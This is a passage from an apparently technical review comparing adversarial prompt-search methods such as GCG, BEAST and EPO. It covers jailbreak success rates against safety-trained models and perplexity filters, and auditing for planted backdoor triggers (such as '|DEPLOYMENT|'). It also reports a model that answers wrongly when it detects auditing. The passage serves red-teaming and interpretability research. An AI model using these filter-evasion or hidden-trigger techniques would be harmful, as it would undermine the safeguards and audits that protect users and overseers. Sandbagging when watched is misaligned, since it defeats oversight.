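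Against Llama 2 7B, adapting the random search lowered the median perplexity of its suffixes from 12 million to 36,045 on the filter's measure, just under the filter's limit. The median measured with Llama 2 7B itself fell from 784,487 to 56,338, compared with about 40 for short pieces of real text. The adapted suffixes contain more English words than the originals but are still nonsense.

A stricter filter lowers the success rate much more. On the first 50 requests against Llama 2 7B, random search succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with the usual one. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95% of real text would pass, the success rate was at most about 25%. The small average losses in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much success would fall if prompts had to be text that people would accept as ordinary.

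Fluency constraints also increase the computation a search needs. The usual filter raised random search's median computation by about half. A filter based on Llama 2 7B's own perplexity left the success rate at 62% but raised computation to nearly seven times the original, because the search had to run the model to check each candidate.

### Comparisons with a compute limit

Beyer and colleagues gave GCG far more computation than BEAST when they measured the two methods' success rates. They estimate that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a round of BEAST takes 2.2 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations and a round of GCG takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴. BEAST ran for 40 rounds and GCG for 250, so GCG used about nine times as much computation in total. They also report GCG results after only five rounds, which took about a fifth as much computation as a full BEAST run. The table shows the share of 100 requests for which at least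 one of fifty replies was harmful.

| Model | BEAST, 40 rounds | GCG, 5 rounds | GCG, 250 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 4% | 4% | 52% |

After five rounds, GCG was well ahead of BEAST on Gemma and roughly level with it on the other models, despite the smaller budget. The comparison is only approximate, because the GCG figures come from an experiment on search objectives, and GCG's 250-round results were 14 or 15 points lower on three of the four models in the paper's main comparison. Still, BEAST doesn't seem to have an advantage here even when computation is scarce, which is when a gradient-free method should do best.

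The same experiment shows that a change of objective can easily hide the effect of the candidates. The usual objective rewards a fixed opening for the reply. Beyer and colleagues also had GCG maximise the entropy of the reply's first token, so that replies would begin in many different ways and some might be harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, five rounds with this objective gave a success rate of 64%, against 46% with the usual one. That 18-point difference is three times the gap between BEAST and five-round GCG on the same model.

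*Claudini* removes several of these differences. Each search gets 10¹⁷ operations and a fixed suffix length, uses no handwritten templates or fluency terms, and has to make the model produce a random string of tokens. BEAST ranks low in this test, which is better evidence that its search is weak than the filter study provides. But random targets may particularly disadvantage methods that propose likely text, since few ordinary sentences lead naturally to a random string. *Claudini* also warns that a method can rank poorly because it relies on something the test removes.

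By Beyer and colleagues' estimates, a fixed budget of 10¹⁷ operations on an 8-billion-parameter model would allow about eleven complete runs of BEAST or 300 rounds of GCG. The BEAST runs would be separate attempts, with only the best result kept, while all 300 GCG rounds could go toward improving one suffix.

### An experiment that varies only the candidates

Four existing methods cover the main combinations of where new tokens come from and where the search can put them.

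| Source of new tokens | Adds tokens only at the end | Changes tokens anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions | BEAST | *FLRT* |
| Gradient | Gradient AutoDAN | GCG |

The published methods differ in other ways too. *FLRT* has its own objective, and the gradient-based AutoDAN uses the model's probabilities alongside the gradient. A fair experiment would use one search loop, such as GCG's, and vary only the source of replacement tokens. The scoring function, starting prompts, template, length and selection rule would stay the same. One version would draw tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, one from a gradient shortlist, one from the model's left-context predictions, and one from a model that reads the text on both sides.

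Ben-Tov and Sharif's framework already includes a control of this kind, RAL, which modifies an existing attack to select candidates with random numbers instead of the gradient. The framework also has AdvDecoding, a beam search that draws tokens from a separate model instead of the one under attack. Comparing AdvDecoding with BEAST in the same loop would show whether it matters which model proposes the tokens.

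Matching the budgets would be straightforward. A gradient calculation takes a forward and a backward pass, which together cost about as much as three forward passes, so ranking by gradient adds about 9% to a round with 32 candidates per prompt and 0.6% to a round with 512. Giving every version the same number of candidates would therefore come close to giving them the same computation. (A separate proposal model would add a cost of its own.)

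The experiment would need many target latents, because the better search might win only slightly more often than it loses. If its true win rate were 55%, a comparison would need about 780 latents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than ADAPT's benchmark has. Each search should also run several times per latent, since GCG's result can change a lot between runs from the same prompt. The experimenters would also have to record the surprisal of every result and compare prompts that are about equally likely, because the version with the gradient shortlist might score higher simply by moving to stranger text.

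A test that needs less compute would isolate the candidates even more completely. Researchers could take a fixed set of partly optimised prompts, as Cardoso and colleagues did, draw the same number of swaps from each source, and report how often a swap helps and by how much. Because no search would follow, the order of writing and the selection rule could not affect the result. The prompts would have to come from several kinds of search, because gradient-ranked swaps have already been tried on prompts from GCG runs.

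## What fluent prompts are needed for

Requiring fluent prompts slows a search or lowers the scores it reaches, and the benefit depends on the purpose of the search. Someone studying an SAE latent needs prompts that let them recognise the pattern it responds to. An auditor may want to know what will go wrong for ordinary users, and someone estimating a failure rate needs prompts like the ones those users write. Researchers who disagree about where candidates should come from often have different purposes.

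### Recognising what a feature responds to

The usual argument for a fluency penalty in interpretability is that people can't make sense of gibberish. Thompson and colleagues designed EPO around this idea. They say that using a larger model to compute cross-entropy makes the prompts easier to understand, but they report no reader ratings.

Some of the paper's own results count against the idea that fluent prompts are needed to interpret a neuron. The strongest prompt listed for the "example" neuron is "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,". Its perplexity of about 3,500 makes it far from fluent, yet its last word shows what the neuron responds to. For a neuron in an earlier layer, even the strongest prompts left the researchers unsure of the pattern. The neuron seemed to respond to words such as "nodal" and "depending" and to list numbers such as "1:", and more natural wording would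 be unlikely to turn these into a single pattern.

Thompson and colleagues also have a way to interpret awkward prompts, which works as well on gibberish as on prose. At each position, they try 32 replacement tokens from the gradient shortlist and record how far the activation falls. If even the best replacement loses most of the activation, the neuron depends on that exact token.

Cardoso and colleagues distinguish two reasons for adding a fluency penalty. It might steer the search away from dead ends, or it might make the final prompts easier to interpret. The first reason did not hold in their GCG runs on 50 hard latents, where heavier penalties lowered activation. However, those runs applied the full penalty from the first round. ADAPT's penalty barely constrains the early search, so the result doesn't show that a late penalty would lower activation as much.

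To test the second reason, three raters judged prompts for 60 latents: the 50 hard ones and ten for which the search had beaten the strongest example from real text. For each latent, they saw a written explanation, some real text that activates it, and three prompts in random order. One prompt came from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT. The raters used this scale:

1. no discernible pattern;
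2. the right general subject, but otherwise uninterpretable;
3. a pattern that makes sense only with the reference material at hand;
4. a clear pattern that differs from the real examples, such as the same idea in another language;
5. an obvious pattern that closely matches the examples.

The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.650 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, though it seemed to narrow their spread slightly. Activation mattered much more. For plain GCG, activation had a correlation of 0.645 with the ratings, which corresponds to about 42% of the variance, and nearly all the prompts that beat the strongest real example were interpretable. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than those from either version of GCG.

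This is the best evidence so far that a search for a latent's pattern can succeed without fluent prompts, but it has weaknesses. The correlation is across different latents, and one that responds to "syn" and its spelling variants is both easy to activate and easy to recognise. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that raising a given latent's activation makes its prompt clearer. Adding ten latents with high activations also widened the range of activations, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

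The penalty may have been too weak to matter. The hard latents came from the last three of the six layers in the benchmark, and activations tend to be much larger in later layers. A weight of 1 might change a prompt very little if the activation is in the tens or hundreds. The experiment covered only ten-token prompts on one small model, and one of the raters was an author of the paper.

The raters also knew the pattern before they read the prompts, so they were judging whether each prompt showed it, whereas a researcher with an unexplained latent has to discover it. Natural context might help more with discovery, because it shows what kind of sentence the important word belongs in. Nobody seems to have run the test with raters who have to guess the pattern.

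*ContextBench* reports a correlation of 0.94 between human fluency ratings and negative cross-entropy on a subset of its examples, so a strong enough penalty on cross-entropy probably does make prompts read better. But an unnatural prompt can still be informative. In one of the benchmark's stories, economists assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the search has to make "rash" a more likely verdict than "sound". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". The sentence is nonsense, but it shows that the search exploited the medical meaning of "rash".

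Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead if they don't reflect how the neuron typically behaves. Any search for the highest activation has this problem, even if its prompts are fluent.

### Failures that users might meet

*Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes the problem of taking a situation in which a model behaves well and finding a related one in which it would behave badly. A commenter on the post objected that enough optimisation can make any model say almost anything. By the commenter's figures, someone who controls the embedding vector at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Choosing real tokens gives less control, but Bhargava and colleagues could nearly always force the correct next token with a few well-chosen ones.

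If auditors required that no input lead to bad output, every current model would probably fail, so the test would not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. A reply in the same discussion suggests testing instead whether a model produces bad output on inputs that nobody designed to break it. Another commenter proposed limiting the search to plausible text, as judged by perplexity.

Users are more likely to trigger a failure by accident when the prompt is natural text. A particular string of ten random tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁵, so no user will type it by chance. A readable prompt may also represent many similar ones. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that GPT-2 completes with senators' names and found that it continued "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represented Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no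 longer held that office. A user could easily encounter either error, and a developer could correct it.

Readability is only a rough guide to whether a failure is general. So many ordinary-looking prompts exist that a strong search may find a readable one that causes a failure only because of its exact wording. *ContextBench* suggests that fluent prompts reveal more general patterns, but doesn't test this directly. An auditor could check by rewording the prompt several times and seeing whether the failure persists.

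Whether a prompt is natural matters much less for deliberate misuse. An attacker can use gibberish as easily as a sentence, unless a perplexity filter blocks it. Some failures on odd prompts also occur in more than one model. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 had completed with toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3, which produced toxic text for 20 of them.

Hidden triggers are another reason to search beyond natural text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, studied models that other researchers had trained to misbehave on a secret cue. The cue for one model was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and two others responded to an exact suffix. Someone who plants a trigger can choose text that no ordinary user would write, so that normal use never reveals it. An auditor who considers only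 likely text may then be unable to find it.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A search that finds no fluent failure may have missed one that exists. The clearest evidence comes from models in which researchers planted the failure. At EPO's 5.1% success rate on the password "flower", an auditor would need 58 independent attempts for a 95% chance of finding it, even though "flower" is a common word and the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for. Three attempts would find nothing about 85% of the time.

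*ContextBench* also includes a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that answers science questions wrongly whenever a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. To find such logs, EPO searched for text that made wrong answers more probable. GPT-4o identified EPO's text every time it was shown alongside three real triggers.

The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect the trigger from known examples. When EPO pushed the activations in the probe's direction, its text caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. EPO could therefore find text that set off the failure, but the original score hadn't led it there. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't train this probe, and would have had only the first, unsuccessful search.

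Repeated runs help, but they can still miss working prompts. ARCA's individual runs on GPT-2 missed 42% of the three-token outputs known to have a working prompt, and nobody knows how many other prompts all the methods missed. Jones and colleagues list certifying that a failure is absent as an unsolved problem.

Random testing gives a weaker but clearer result. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produce no failures, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that kind of use is below 0.1%. The auditor can't infer such a limit from 3,000 optimiser prompts that produce no failures, because those prompts are not a random sample from any known source.

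### Text on which two models disagree

Researchers sometimes want to replace a model with something simpler, such as a circuit or a smaller model trained to imitate it. The replacement has to work on the text people will give it. Models learn a great deal about ordinary text in training and very little about random strings, so even a good replacement may differ greatly from the original on random strings. Such a difference shows only that the two don't compute exactly the same thing, whereas disagreement on natural text is a sign that the replacement will mislead someone who relies on it.

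The relevant text is even narrower for a circuit, because researchers claim only that it explains one task, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested each circuit only on inputs for its own task. They suggest using worst-case disagreement in automatic circuit-finding methods, which would probably produce more robust circuits.

Arbitrary strings are useful for some purposes. Two independently trained models are unlikely to respond to gibberish in the same way, so close agreement could be evidence that someone copied one from the other. Nonsense can also help train one model to imitate another. In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), a student model learned from a generator's text to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the generator could only repeat common tokens, the student reached 56.3% accuracy. A better generator still wrote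 nonsense, but with more varied words, and the student reached 65.1%, so variety seems to have mattered more than meaning.

Most published comparisons of models on natural text take the text from an existing collection. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds groups of words that one model predicts better than another, such as "were" in "if you were" or exclamation marks after emotional statements. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* uses 1,000 prompts that real users sent to chatbots.

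Haselhorst and colleagues also rank existing prompts, but they first build the model to compare against. They train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the activations still differ. The training prompts are unlikely to include a secret trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. On prompts that trigger this behaviour, the gap between the suspect model's activations and the copy's was 204 standard deviations above the average for benign prompts, compared with 3.7 on similar prompts that don't trigger it.

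Natural text near a trigger can therefore give an auditor a clue without requiring a search for the trigger. The clue was sometimes weak, as the gaps for these near misses ranged from 0.5 to 33 standard deviations across eight models with planted behaviours. The test may also have been somewhat easy, because the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A language model with no information about the triggers wrote most of the prompts.

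*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes pairs of sentences for which two models give opposite answers about which is likelier. Some pairs come from a corpus, and others were created by repeatedly editing natural sentences to make the models disagree. People then judge which sentence in each pair seems more probable, and their choices show which model better matches human judgment. The sentences need to read naturally because people can't usefully judge which of two meaningless strings is likelier.

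Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo to find text whose surprisal under one model falls within a chosen low range. The sampler starts from random tokens and changes them until the text becomes likely. For each text x, they compute

D(x) = surprisal under A − surprisal under B.

A strongly negative D means that the text is much more predictable to A than to B. If A were a model of computer code and B a model of mathematics, "i=i+1" would have a very negative D, because it is ordinary code but a false equation. Liu and colleagues estimate how many texts have each value of D, first for text that is likely under A and then for text that is likely under B. They exclude the very lowest surprisals, where repetitive text is concentrated.

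These counts don't measure how often the models disagree in use, because every text in the range counts equally. For example, a 12-token text with a cross-entropy of 3.7 is about 163,000 (e¹²) times as likely under the model as one with a cross-entropy of 4.7, but each adds one to the count. A range also usually contains far more texts at its unlikely end than at its likely end, so less fluent texts make up most of the count.

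*MATE-KD* (2021) comes closer to using a language model's own suggestions. It hides some words in a training example and has a masked language model fill them in. But it also trains that model to make a teacher model and a student model disagree as much as possible, so the suggestions are no longer ordinary predictions and may become less natural as training goes on.

No published search seems to draw tokens from one of the models under comparison, as BEAST does, and keep those on which the other model disagrees most. Such a search would be easy to build. It would draw text from one model, A, and score it by log p_A(x) − log p_B(x), where B is the other model. The average score over samples from A, before any selection, is the KL divergence between the two models, so these samples would measure their overall disagreement. The search would have to run in both directions, because samples from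 A rarely include text that is likely only under B.

Selection could still favour odd text. If A gives "harbour" a probability of 20% and B gives it 1%, the token scores 3.0 nats. A token with a probability of 0.1% under A and one in a hundred million under B scores 11.5 nats, so the search would select it over "harbour" if it drew both.

### How often a failure will occur

Estimating a failure rate requires prompts in the proportions in which people send them. Fluency does not ensure this and can even make the estimate worse. Suppose 1% of users paste an error log into their request, and the model under test fails on 20% of those requests and on no others. The true failure rate is 0.2%. If the model that proposes prompts writes such a request once in 100,000 draws, the estimated rate is 0.0002%, a thousand times too low. Better sampling from the same proposal model would make the estimate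 more precise without correcting this error.

Reweighting could correct the estimate if the searcher knew how likely real users were to send each prompt, but searchers usually don't know this. Seeing a single failure would also take about 500,000 draws on average. A fluency penalty would make the estimate worse by penalizing error logs, typing mistakes and half-finished sentences, which tend to have high perplexity.

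A sample of real requests, or a model fine-tuned on one, would be a better source of prompts than a general language model, but either would represent only the people and period the sample came from. Attackers change their prompts in response to what works, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests does not predict how often an attacker will succeed.
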